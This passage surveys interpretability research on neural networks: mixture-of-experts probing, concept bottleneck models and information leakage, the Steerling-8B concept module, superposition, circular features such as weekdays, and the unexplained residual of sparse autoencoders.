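In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested whether the pattern holds in real language models. They trained probes for 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of computer code, on the neurons of 12 models. For each concept, they looked for the layer where a probe using one to 64 neurons did best, and in mixtures of experts they also looked for the best expert. Single neurons predicted the concepts considerably better in experts than in ordinary MLPs. The advantage was larger in models that used a smaller share of their experts for each token. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, did better than an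 ordinary model from the same family that uses 7 billion.

The method favours experts, however. Herbst and colleagues chose the best result from every expert in every layer, so a mixture of experts had many more chances of a good match. They also tested each expert only on the tokens routed to it, to measure what the expert itself represents. This means the router has already done part of the sorting, which can also skew the balance between examples with and without the concept. If 95% of the tokens sent to an expert contain the concept, a probe that always predicts the concept gets an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.97. Measuring how well the neuron would detect the concept for the whole model would require counting the tokens that never reached it.

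Herbst and colleagues then describe whole experts instead of individual neurons. They had a language model label hundreds of experts and concluded that many perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. There are far fewer experts than neurons to label, but each expert is a network with many neurons, and a label for its task doesn't explain how it performs that task.

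Other designs try to make the experts simpler. Chaudhari and colleagues describe two of these, MoE-X and Monet. MoE-X combines wide experts with routing that takes sparsity into account. Monet greatly increases the number of experts so that people can edit the model's abilities by switching experts on or off. *Interpretable by Construction* builds on Monet with experts so small that each computes a single simple function, and up to 12 are active per layer for each token. Its groups of experts specialised in areas such as computer code, biomedical text and academic citations without supervision. The researcher says that individual experts have not yet been shown to have single meanings, and that the test models had fewer than a billion parameters and trained for less than a day.

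### Training a network to suit an SAE

A less drastic approach keeps the network's design and trains it so that an SAE can describe its activations more easily. The designer attaches SAEs to an ordinary network and adds their reconstruction and sparsity losses to the prediction loss. The network keeps using its original activations, but the added losses push these towards sums of a few atoms. Training could also lower the reconstruction loss by shrinking the activations without making them easier to describe, since halving them all would cut the squared error to a quarter. The reconstruction loss therefore has to take the size of the activations into account.

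In a small experiment, researchers tried this on a character-level model with four layers and 64 coordinates, trained on Shakespeare. To check that the network itself had changed, they discarded the SAEs and trained new ones on the finished network. At about 50 active entries, inserting the new SAEs raised the prediction loss less than inserting SAEs trained on an ordinary network. The improvement was reliable in most layers but not in the third. Training with the added losses also slightly lowered the network's own loss, perhaps by reducing overfitting to such a small set of texts.

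Joint training therefore did not reduce performance, though it required extra computation, and the model was too small to show whether the same would hold for a large one. The experiment also did not systematically test whether people could understand the dictionary entries. The researchers acknowledge that a network could lower these losses by combining several features in one entry, although they saw no sign of this in their own work with the entries. As with any post hoc dictionary, whatever the SAEs leave out can still affect the output.

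### Sparse connections instead of sparse codes

Even when only a few neurons are active, each can be connected to thousands of others, which makes it hard to trace how one affects the next. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) therefore trained language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed every part of the model that the task didn't need.

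The circuits that remained often contained neurons and coordinates of the model's state that matched natural concepts, with a few connections whose purpose was easy to interpret. Such a circuit is closer to an explanation of the computation than a list of active entries, because it shows how one concept leads to another. The whole path can also be inspected, including the attention and the state passed between layers, which the ParityTransformer's codes leave out. But the tasks were hand-made, so the results show that someone can explain a behaviour chosen in advance, which is easier than finding an unknown fault.

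Gao and colleagues found that making the weights sparser made the models more interpretable but less capable. Larger models offered a better trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

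## Does naming the entries in advance fix what they mean?

In most of the designs described so far, someone has to work out after training what each entry stands for. A designer who already knows which factors matter can instead name the entries first, collect labels for them, and train each entry to match its label. Every entry has a stated meaning from the start. But a label fixes the entry's value only roughly, and a predictor can use small differences in that value that have nothing to do with the name.

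### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older idea in which an encoder g turns an image into one number for each named concept, and a predictor f computes the answer from those numbers alone. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might be bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the answer might be a grade for the severity of arthritis. Training requires labels for both the concepts and the task, but the trained model needs neither for a new image. The code is short because there are few concepts, but it isn't necessarily sparse, since many of its entries may be non-zero at once.

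Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

- **Independent:** the encoder learns to match the concept labels, and the predictor learns from the true labels. The two meet only when the system is in use.
- **Sequential:** the encoder learns first, as above, and the predictor then learns from the encoder's outputs.
- **Joint:** both learn together, by minimising

$$\sum_i\Big(\ell\big(y_i,f(g(x_i))\big)+\lambda\sum_j \ell_j\big(c_{ij},g_j(x_i)\big)\Big)$$

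Here $c_{ij}$ is the label of concept j on image i. At λ = 0 the concept labels have no influence and the model is an ordinary network. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

They tested these on 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour, and on 36,369 knee X-rays in which radiologists had graded ten findings. The table gives the percentage of errors for birds and the root-mean-square error for knees, where severity runs from 0 to 3. For the ordinary network, the concept errors come from linear probes trained afterwards.

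| Training | Species | Bird attributes | Knee severity | Knee findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 | 0.680 |

The bottleneck did not reduce performance on the knee task, but it lowered accuracy on the bird task by six or seven percentage points. Joint training recovered most of that loss. These results date from 2020 and used the vision networks of the time, but the comparison between training orders is still the standard one.

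Joint training gave the lowest attribute errors of all for birds, so those errors are no sign of a problem with it, but an experiment on knees is. When Koh and colleagues lowered λ from 1 to 0.01 and then replaced the encoder's values with the true ones, the predictions got slightly worse. The predictor evidently relied on something in those entries other than the findings they were named after.

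A label also doesn't determine what evidence an entry responds to. In another test, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, then shuffled the backgrounds in the test images. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of these images, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models, so the named entries helped. But the bottleneck models got about 7% of the attributes wrong, roughly twice the rate on the original photographs. Some of the "wing colour" entries had probably learned to respond partly to the background.

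### How a named entry carries something else

Suppose an entry called "striped" has the value 0.90 on animals of class A and 0.80 on animals of class B. A person reads both values as "yes". A predictor with a weight of 100 on the entry and a bias of −85 gives class A a score of 5 and class B a score of −5. Through this effect, called leakage, the predictor separates the classes perfectly even though the person reads the entry the same way for both.

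Joint training encourages this leakage because a small gap between the classes' entries can lower the prediction loss much more than it raises the concept loss. Suppose the two classes are equally common and annotators marked 85% of the photographs in each as striped, with nothing in the photographs to predict which ones. The concept loss alone would put the entry at 0.85 for both classes. Moving it to 0.90 for one class and 0.80 for the other raises the average concept loss (cross-entropy) from 0.423 to 0.433, but lowers the prediction loss from 0.693, the loss from guessing, to 0.007. With this predictor, the leaking model has the lower total loss unless λ, the weight on the concept loss, is above about 67. Koh and colleagues used 0.01 for birds and 1 for knees.

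A larger λ doesn't remove the incentive either. Halving the gap reduces its penalty to about a quarter, and doubling the predictor's weight then keeps the scores almost as far apart as before. So a stronger concept loss mainly makes the leak smaller and harder to detect, unless something also limits the predictor's weights or adds noise to the entries.

Leakage can also occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) trained a sequential model on synthetic data with three mutually exclusive concepts. The encoder never received the task labels, yet a predictor trained on its outputs was 95.9% accurate. Some of this accuracy was legitimate, because the true concepts also predicted the task better than the 60% expected from guessing. A plot of the encoder's outputs, which needed only two dimensions because the concepts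 were mutually exclusive, gave stronger evidence of leakage. The encoder had distorted the input so mildly that the original boundary between the task's classes was still recognisable.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes this geometrically, with the encoder projecting the data onto a few directions and the projection keeping some of the data's structure. The paper discusses an example from the same line of work, in which the task is to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even and the code has entries for only two digits, for example 3 and 4. If the entries are yes or no, the best possible accuracy is about 60%, because the predictor can be certain about two of the ten digits and has to guess on the rest. If the entries are graded, a 9 may get a slightly higher value for 3 than an 8 does, or a slightly lower value for 4, and the predictor can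 learn such patterns.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu and colleagues, 2021) used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects an output, to examine models for Koh and colleagues' two datasets. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), their analysis showed that graded values let the predictor use information about other concepts or the task.

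Sequential training is often recommended. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) favours it as a compromise that mitigates leakage, because the encoder learns without regard to the task. Training then doesn't reward the encoder for creating a gap between 0.90 and 0.80, but a gap can still arise, for instance because class B's stripes are fainter, and the predictor can use it. Independent training prevents the predictor from learning to use the gap, since it trains only on zeros and ones, which give no basis for a threshold at 0.85. Its weakness is that, in use, the predictor receives uncertain and sometimes wrong values, which were absent from its training.

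### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to round every entry to yes or no before the predictor receives it. In the striped example, both classes then have the value 1, so the predictor again does no better than chance. A model with yes-or-no entries can't distinguish two species that share every listed attribute, however different they look. Even a milder restriction can reduce accuracy. When Koh and colleagues gave the jointly trained bird predictor probabilities between 0 and 1 instead of unbounded scores, its error rate rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, though they suspected this was because training became harder.

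Rounding doesn't fully stop the leak. With 112 attributes and an error rate of 3.1%, a typical bird has three or four wrong entries. If gulls photographed at sea regularly get a wrong "webbed feet: no" and other gulls don't, the predictor can use that pattern of errors as evidence that the photograph was taken at sea, which no attribute describes. Joint training can strengthen such patterns wherever they lower the prediction loss by more than they raise the penalty for wrong entries.

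Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number, to avoid the loss of accuracy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) objects that these models may be even less interpretable than ordinary concept bottleneck models, because richer representations tend to leak more information. If a single number labelled "striped" can separate two classes, a vector of sixteen numbers with the same label can separate far more.

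A third possibility is to measure the leak. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information about the answer that the graded values ĉ add to the hard values c:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer. In the striped example, knowing only "yes" leaves one bit of uncertainty between two equally common classes. Knowing whether the value is 0.90 or 0.80 leaves none, so the leakage is one bit, which is all the information the task requires.

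*In Defense of Information Leakage* distinguishes two kinds of leakage. Task leakage occurs when an entry has more information about the answer than its true concept does. Inter-concept leakage occurs when an entry has information about another concept, as "striped" would if it were 0.90 on hoofed animals and 0.80 on the rest. Inter-concept leakage matters to a reader even if the predictions stay the same, because the reasons for them are attributed to the wrong concepts. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) also takes an information-theoretic approach. However, estimating information among a hundred graded entries takes a lot of data, and a measure that checks one entry at a time can miss information that several carry together.

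Finally, a designer can accept that the list of names is incomplete and add a separate place for the missing information. Koh and colleagues discuss a direct channel from the input to the answer, but point out that changing one concept then no longer isolates its effect, because the channel may carry the same concept. Concept bottleneck generative models, from 2024, add a set of unlabelled entries beside the labelled ones and an extra loss that pushes the two sets towards orthogonal directions. If this works, the labelled entries are less likely to leak, but part of every prediction may then depend on entries that have no name.

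### Steerling-8B

The largest test of this last idea is an 8-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs, which released the weights in February 2026. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes about 33,000 known concepts, whose names were fixed in advance, and about 100,000 discovered concepts that the model learns for itself. The model is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked words, but Guide Labs has also built the same concept module into models that predict the next token.

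The module sits between the last transformer layer and the output head, the linear map that gives each possible token a score (its logit). Let h be the hidden state that leaves the last layer. Two small encoders turn h into an activation between 0 and 1 for every concept, and each concept has a learned vector, which is its atom. The module then rebuilds the state as

$$\bar h=\underbrace{\sum_i k_iK_i}_{\hat k}+\underbrace{\sum_j u_jU_j}_{\hat u}+\varepsilon$$

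where $k_i$ and $K_i$ are the activations and atoms of the known concepts, $u_j$ and $U_j$ those of the discovered ones, and ε is a residual for whatever remains. The design that Guide Labs published in December 2025 had no residual. Because the head is linear, the logit of any token is exactly the sum of one contribution per concept plus the residual's.

For example, a state h = (3, 1) might have only one active known concept, "legal", with activation 1 and atom (2, 0). If the discovered concepts add (0.8, 0.6), the residual is (0.2, 0.4). If the head's weights for the word "court" are (1, 1), the logit for that word is 4, with 2 from "legal", 1.4 from the discovered concepts and 0.6 from the residual.

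Guide Labs trains the module and the whole network together, on the sum of four losses:

1. The **language-modelling loss** is the usual prediction loss, computed from the rebuilt state.
2. The **concept presence loss** trains the known activations. The labels say only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk of text, so the loss combines the activations $p_t$ on the chunk's tokens into the probability that it occurs at least once, $1-\prod_t(1-p_t)$, and compares that with the label.
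3. The **independence loss** is the squared covariance between the known part and the discovered part over a batch. It discourages the discovered concepts from repeating what the known ones already encode.
4. The **reconstruction loss** trains the discovered part to equal h minus the known part that the true labels would give. In the example its target is (3, 1) − (2, 0) = (1, 1).

Each leaves some room for an entry's meaning to drift from its name. If "legal" has an activation of 0.02 on every token in a 100-token chunk, the combined probability is 87%, so a faint activation everywhere satisfies the presence loss nearly as well as a strong one on the right word. The independence loss removes only linear relationships, and only between the two groups, so one known concept can still carry information about another. None of the four restricts how many entries are active. Because the activations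 are graded and the prediction loss affects them, the incentive in the striped example applies here too.

The labels come from an annotator model, so "legal" means whatever that model marks as legal. The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), describes a pipeline that extracted free-form tags from millions of documents, merged them into the 33,000 concepts, and trained the annotator, which then labelled over a trillion tokens.

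### What Guide Labs reports

Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, and its concept module makes up 4% of its parameters. Madsen and colleagues report that its average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. In smaller models spanning a thousandfold range of compute, the performance lost by making the model interpretable was also small and constant.

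Steerling's low overhead is not very surprising, because it restricts only the final step, where the discovered concepts and the residual can supply whatever the named concepts leave out. If the residual holds everything that remains, the rebuilt state is simply h. The ParityTransformer, which multiplies training compute roughly eightfold, has a sparse code in every layer. The overhead matters less than how much of Steerling's prediction actually comes from the named concepts.

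Guide Labs reports that over 84% of the token-level contribution on held-out text comes from the concept module, which includes both known and discovered concepts. In the "court" example, the module supplied 3.4 of the logit's 4 points, or 85%, but only half of the logit came from a concept named before training. The 84% is therefore an upper limit on the share from concepts named in advance. The other 16% comes from the residual, which has no entries to read.

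Shares of a logit can also mislead. If the concept module adds 8.4 to both "yes" and "no", and the residual adds 1.6 to "yes" only, the module accounts for 84% of the logit for "yes" but has no influence on the choice between the two. A more convincing test is to remove the residual and rerun the benchmarks. Guide Labs did this and found only a small effect on several of them, which is decent evidence that performance on those benchmarks doesn't depend mostly on the residual. An equivalent test of the named concepts would remove both the residual and the discovered concepts.

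Known concepts were detectable in new text with an AUC of 96.2%, meaning a passage containing a concept scores higher for it than a passage without it about 96% of the time. At that AUC, a threshold that catches 90% of the concepts present could still wrongly flag 10% of those absent. With 33,000 concepts, that would attach about 3,300 wrong names to each passage. A stricter threshold would attach fewer names but miss more of the concepts present.

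Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) tracks four measures as models grow: how accurately the module detects concepts, how separate the known and discovered parts are, how much of the prediction passes through concepts, and how well the words a concept promotes match its name. All four improved with compute. Larger models mainly improved detection and separation, while more data mainly improved the match with names. In the company's smaller experiments from December 2025, detection stayed flat across model sizes, so the trend may depend on the range of models or the measurement method.

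The first two measures are close to losses that the model trains on, so they improve with more training, as expected. The fourth is the most informative about meaning. None of them tests for leakage. A simple check would be to round the known activations to zero or one, as in a hard bottleneck, and see how much the prediction loss rises. A large rise would mean that the model relies on gradations in the activations that the names don't describe.

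All these results are the developer's own, and there seems to be no published independent test of the interpretability claims. The public weights make such a test possible, and Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes running the model on a local machine. In an early forum post on *Steerling-8B*, a user objected that training activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable while the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. This is wrong as stated for the output head, because every activation enters the logits and changing it changes them. The objection is stronger for earlier layers. If the middle layers have already determined that the next word will be "Paris", a concept for French cities may become active because of that. The concept would then accurately describe what the model is about to write but poorly explain why.

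### Mixing named and learned entries

Other hybrids keep a learned dictionary and name part of it. A concept bottleneck sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from an ordinary SAE on a frozen network, discards entries that are hard to interpret or don't steer the output, and adds entries trained on a list of concepts the user wants. This addresses a common complaint about SAEs, that the dictionary may lack the concept someone needs.

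Labels can also counteract absorption. In the labrador example, the sparsity penalty favoured a "dog" entry that stays at zero on labradors. If the entry is labelled, each labrador it misses adds to the concept loss, and if that increase outweighs the reduction in the sparsity penalty, the entry learns to activate on labradors too. Labels can only help with concepts on the list, and the unlabelled entries still need interpreting in the usual way.

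Information pursuit replaces the fixed list of entries with questions that the system asks one at a time. Each question q has an answer q(x) for the input x, and the next question is the one whose answer is expected to reveal most about the label, given the answers so far:

$$q_{\text{next}}=\arg\max_q\; I\big(q(X);\,Y\mid \text{answers so far}\big)$$

With four equally likely birds, a question whose answer is yes for two of them yields one bit of information, while one whose answer is yes for only one yields 0.81 bits, so the system asks the first. It stops when the label is certain enough. The procedure resembles matching pursuit, but it chooses questions by how much they reveal about the label rather than how well they reconstruct the input. The explanation is a short list of questions and answers whose length varies with the difficulty of the input.

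A person or a language model can write the questions, or the system can learn them jointly with the classifier. Each learned question is a vector in the embedding space of a model such as CLIP, which maps pictures and phrases into the same space. The answer depends on how well the picture's vector matches the question's. Training adjusts the question vectors so that a few answers are enough to classify the image. To keep the questions readable, a designer can replace each vector with that of the nearest phrase. The name and the answer then both come from CLIP, so a question called "red wings" may get a yes for any photograph of a cardinal, even if the wings aren't visible. If the classifier receives the degree of match instead of a yes or no, it can again apply a threshold of 0.85.

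## What does a sparse code miss in a deep network?

Whether a person names the entries or training finds them, a sparse code gives each entry one direction and one number. It describes a network's state x as

$$x\approx b+\sum_i z_i\,d_i$$

where b is a fixed offset, the $d_i$ are atoms, and only a few of the entries $z_i$ are non-zero. This works well if each factor has a single direction and a single strength, few factors are present at once, and the contribution of one doesn't depend on the others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, collect evidence that several of these conditions fail in real networks.

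Joint training might help, because the network could learn to represent things in the form the code requires. But nearly all the experiments on these failures used dictionaries trained on frozen networks, so we mostly have to infer the effect of joint training from how the designs work.

### Why networks pack features together

Elhage and colleagues' toy model shows why directions in a network would overlap. The model compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter state h = Wx, then rebuilds the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). If there are two features and the state is a single number, the model can represent one feature and drop the other, or it can represent both in opposite directions, W = (1, −1). With opposite directions, if only the first feature is present, with value 1, the state is 1 and the output is ReLU(1, −1) = (1, 0), which is correct. The second feature alone also comes back correctly.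 If both have the value 1, the state is 0 and the model recovers neither.

The better arrangement depends on how often the features coincide. Suppose each feature is present independently with probability p, and its value when present is uniform between 0 and 1. Dropping one feature and always guessing its average gives a mean squared error of p/3 − p²/4. If the two features instead share a dimension, in opposite directions and with no bias, the error is p²/3, because errors occur only when both are present. Sharing is better whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the error is 0.003 with sharing and 0.031 without.

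With more features, the loss on inputs that contain a single feature of value 1 is

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2+b_i)\big)^2+\sum_{i\neq j}I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2$$

where $W_i$ is the direction of feature i and $I_i$ its importance. The first sum falls as the model represents more features. The second is interference, and ReLU removes it wherever two directions point away from each other. A negative bias also clears small positive overlaps. Without ReLU, overlap costs the same whatever its sign, and the model never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

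When Elhage and colleagues varied a feature's sparsity and importance, their model switched abruptly between leaving the feature out, storing it in dimensions shared with other features, and giving it its own dimension. They say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

### Computing with packed features

A layer in a deep network also has to compute new features from the ones it receives. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024) in which one layer detects every pair of yes-or-no features without giving any pair its own neuron. Each neuron connects to a random set of features and outputs the number present minus 1, or zero if none are present. A neuron connected to "red", "car" and "wet" is active when at least two of the three are present.

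The next layer reads out "red car" by averaging the neurons connected to both "red" and "car". Suppose there are three of these, and each has a third connection, one to "wet", one to "loud" and one to "old". For a red car, all three output 1, so the average is 1. For a wet car, only the neuron connected to "wet" outputs 1, so the average is 1/3. With many neurons and few features present, these false readings become small.

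A dictionary trained on this layer could contain an atom for "red car" with an accurate entry, but the entry wouldn't show how the layer detects the combination. The rule for detecting it is spread over the weights of many neurons, each of which also helps to detect many other pairs.

Computing new features also takes more dimensions than storing them. If few features are present at a time, a layer can store d′ yes-or-no features in a number of dimensions proportional to log d′. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove that a network of fixed depth and precision needs a width of roughly √d′ to be able to compute any chosen list of d′ pairs. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, a million features need about 20 dimensions for storage and 1,000 for computation. The bound applies to networks that can handle a family of tasks, so a network for a single task may need less width.

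Being able to read a combination of features from a layer also doesn't show that the network uses it. Hänni and colleagues prove that suitable random weights already make every pairwise combination readable, so a probe for "red car" could succeed on a layer that has learned nothing about cars.

It is less clear how often training finds such schemes. Braun and other colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than that of a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the other 50. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that this advantage disappeared without an unintended mixing of features in the task.

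Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the mixing and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of its square, which increases the penalty for ignoring a feature. The network now handled all the features, using 5 to 7 neurons for each, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When they copied one feature's pattern of activity onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. So a small network can learn to compute this way, but whether it does depends on the loss.

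Some jointly trained designs restrict neuron sharing more than others. The ParityTransformer's code lists what each MLP block receives, but the block itself is ordinary and can still compute with shared neurons. The Sparse Transformer keeps only eight neurons active per layer, so it can't average over dozens of them. It might still share its 8,192 neurons among combinations that rarely occur together, and its automated interpretability scores wouldn't rule this out. Weight-sparse networks restrict sharing most directly, because a neuron with few connections can take part in few computations, though this reduces their capability.

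### Cutting a circle into arcs

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) asked whether some features need a plane instead of a line in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They count a feature as irreducibly multi-dimensional if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. A circle qualifies, because a point's horizontal position restricts its vertical position and both are usually non-zero. Latitude and longitude don't qualify if they vary independently, and neither do dog breeds with one direction each, because a dog has only one breed.

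Suppose a feature can be anywhere on a circle of radius 1, like the hour hand of a clock. Two signed entries, one for each coordinate, describe every point exactly, but nearly every point needs both. If the code allows only one active entry, training has to spread atoms around the circle and use the nearest one. Each atom then covers an arc:

| Atoms around the circle | Arc covered by each | Average squared error |
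|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0.182 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.050 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 0.013 |
| 32 | 11.25° | 0.003 |

Each doubling of the number of atoms cuts the error to about a quarter. The L1 penalty is also lower for arcs, because the absolute values of the two coordinates add up to 1.27 on average, while the single coefficient for an arc is never above 1. Someone reading the 16-atom dictionary would find that each atom covers about 45 minutes of the clock face and that no atom represents the time itself.

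Engels and colleagues used this effect to search for circles. They grouped SAE atoms that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. All three ranked in the top 28 of 1,000 groups on a measure of irreducibility. The dictionary therefore captured the circles, but it split each one across several atoms that the researchers had to group to recover it.

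Engels and colleagues then tested whether larger models use the circles to answer questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. Both did much better on months, getting 125 and 143 of 144 right. In early layers, the researchers moved the state at the day's name to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the state to its average. This changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole state at that word. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, so a circle in the activations doesn't show that the model can calculate with it.

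### Are weekdays really a circle?

A sparse code can represent the seven weekdays exactly with seven atoms, one active for each day, but it leaves out the order of the days. If the days are arranged in order on a circle, "two days later" is the same rotation for every day, instead of the seven separate rules that unrelated entries need.

The circle would matter more if positions between the days also meant something. Engels and colleagues found some evidence of this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" moved the state towards Sunday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this further and concluded that weekdays behave like seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

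The main results come from Llama 3.1 8B. Moving the state around the circle in equal steps at an early layer changed the output little near each day and quickly between days. Clock times moved the state by at most 6.3° around the circle, although neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Moving the state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along the direction that separates late times from early ones, which lies outside the plane of the circle, shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

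Gupta and colleagues also tried sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday". These mostly moved the state along one day's radius towards the centre of the circle, rather than around the circle towards the other day. This suits a sparse code quite well, because each day could have one entry whose value shows how certain that day is.

The test for separate states isn't conclusive. It assumes that a model is less sensitive to small changes around states that normally occur, an effect researchers don't fully understand. The model's output scores for the weekday names also explain part of the step pattern. And concepts with few values, such as the seven weekdays, are the most likely to look discrete. Shi and colleagues describe a stronger candidate for a continuous feature, a curve along which a model represents a running count of characters. They also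 cite Bhalla and colleagues (2026), who found that five SAE designs used far more atoms to cover such shapes than the shapes have dimensions.

### Matching the code to the shape

One response is to choose an encoder that suits the shape of the features. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) work out which shapes each common encoder can detect. A ReLU entry is active on only one side of a flat boundary. Suppose the states for "cold", "lukewarm" and "scalding" are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 0). An entry that is active for lukewarm but not for cold must also be active for scalding, so no ReLU entry can detect lukewarm alone.

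TopK chooses entries by comparing them with each other, so it can separate concepts by their angles. But it gives every input the same number of entries, whether the input's concept has one dimension or five. Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder called SpaDE to allow for both curved boundaries and different dimensions, and report that it finds concepts that other SAEs miss. But to choose the right encoder, a designer needs to know how a network arranges its concepts, and Hindupur and colleagues say that there is still no complete answer to this.

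A designer could also put entries in groups and penalise each group by its length, $\sqrt{z_1^2+z_2^2}$ for a pair. Every point on the circle then has a penalty of 1, so splitting the circle into arcs would barely improve the training objective. A reader would see one active group whose angle gives the time. This is only a calculation for an ideal circle, and the designer would have to set the size of each group in advance. Putting several numbers under one name also leaves more room for leakage, as in concept embedding models.

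Nested dictionaries such as Matryoshka SAEs might add a broad "afternoon" entry above the narrow ones. But Shi and colleagues point out that nesting builds a hierarchy into the dictionary without showing that the model uses it.

Even if joint training removes the arcs, the code could still miss a circular feature. In the 16-atom dictionary, neighbouring atoms have an inner product of 0.92. The maximum for any two atoms in the ParityTransformer is 0.045, so it can't divide a circle among similar atoms. If the network learns a nearly orthogonal atom for each weekday, a reader can find the day from a single entry. But it could instead record an angle in the relative sizes of two entries, and someone inspecting entries one at a time would miss the angle. The attention layers also receive the state without the code, so they could still use a circle.

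### Features that are almost always active

Some information is relevant to nearly every token, such as how formal a text is or how far into it the token occurs. The offset b can represent the average value of such a feature, but the code's entries have to represent the variation around that average. If entries can't be negative, each feature needs two opposite atoms, one for values above the average and one for values below it, and one of them is active on almost every token. With TopK and K = 40, ten such features would take up a quarter of the active entries in nearly every code.

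An L1 penalty can remove weak features of this kind. As with the faint colours, any strength below λ/2 gets no entry, so a feature that varies by 0.1 above and below its average never appears in the code if λ is above 0.2. If 500 such features had directions at right angles to each other, a later layer could still read them all, but the code would leave out a total squared length of 5 on every token, more than the 4 it would lose by dropping a single feature of strength 2.

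The evidence that language models have many dense features is only indirect. *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, 2025) found that the tokens SAEs reconstruct badly are mostly the same across SAE sizes and sparsities. Engels hypothesizes that SAEs systematically miss parts of the state that contain dense features.

Shi and colleagues describe similar evidence from an earlier study of SAE scaling by Gao and colleagues. As the dictionary grew, its error fell as the −0.26 power of its size on GPT-2 activations, but only as the −0.04 power on random Gaussian data of the same dimension. At those rates, a dictionary 16 times larger would cut the error by about half on the activations and by a tenth on the random data. If part of a network's state resembles dense noise, a larger dictionary will capture little more of it.

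Some dense directions don't need an entry because they barely affect the output. Braun and colleagues' local SAE used hundreds of atoms for one such direction. When dense information does matter, joint training encourages the network to spread it among other entries. In a French text, for example, the atoms for individual words could each include a little of the direction for "French". The code would then represent the language without a separate entry for it, much as the atom for "labrador" absorbed "dog". A designer could avoid this by exempting a small, fixed set of entries from the sparsity penalty and labelling them once. That would make the code longer, and it would work only if a few entries were enough for the dense information that matters.

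### What is left over

The part of the state that a dictionary doesn't rebuild is its residual, which some researchers call dark matter. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studied it in SAEs for Gemma 2. For one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, Shi and colleagues give the fitted share of the variance that a dictionary with N atoms leaves unexplained as

$$0.186+2.708\,N^{-0.317}$$

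| Atoms | Unexplained variance from the formula |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31% |
| 131,072 | 25% |
| 1,048,576 | 22% |
| Unlimited | 18.6% |

By this formula, halving the part that can shrink takes about nine times as many atoms. The last row extrapolates beyond the dictionaries the researchers measured, so it isn't a proven limit. It also applies only to this kind of SAE, and another kind of code might do better.

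A linear regression on the original state predicted part of the residual, with an average R² across the residual's coordinates between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the SAE. The predictable part could reflect ordinary features that the SAE hasn't yet learned, or it could come from systematic fitting errors. For instance, if an SAE makes every entry 10% too small, the residual is mostly a tenth of the state, so it can be predicted from the state.

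At a fixed L0, larger dictionaries reduced the predictable part of the error, while the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant. SAEs trained on the unpredictable part also reconstructed it less well, and their entries were less interpretable. This suggests that the unpredictable part doesn't consist only of sparse features that a larger dictionary would capture. The difference in reconstruction was small, though, with 59% of the variance unexplained compared with 54% for SAEs trained on the predictable part.

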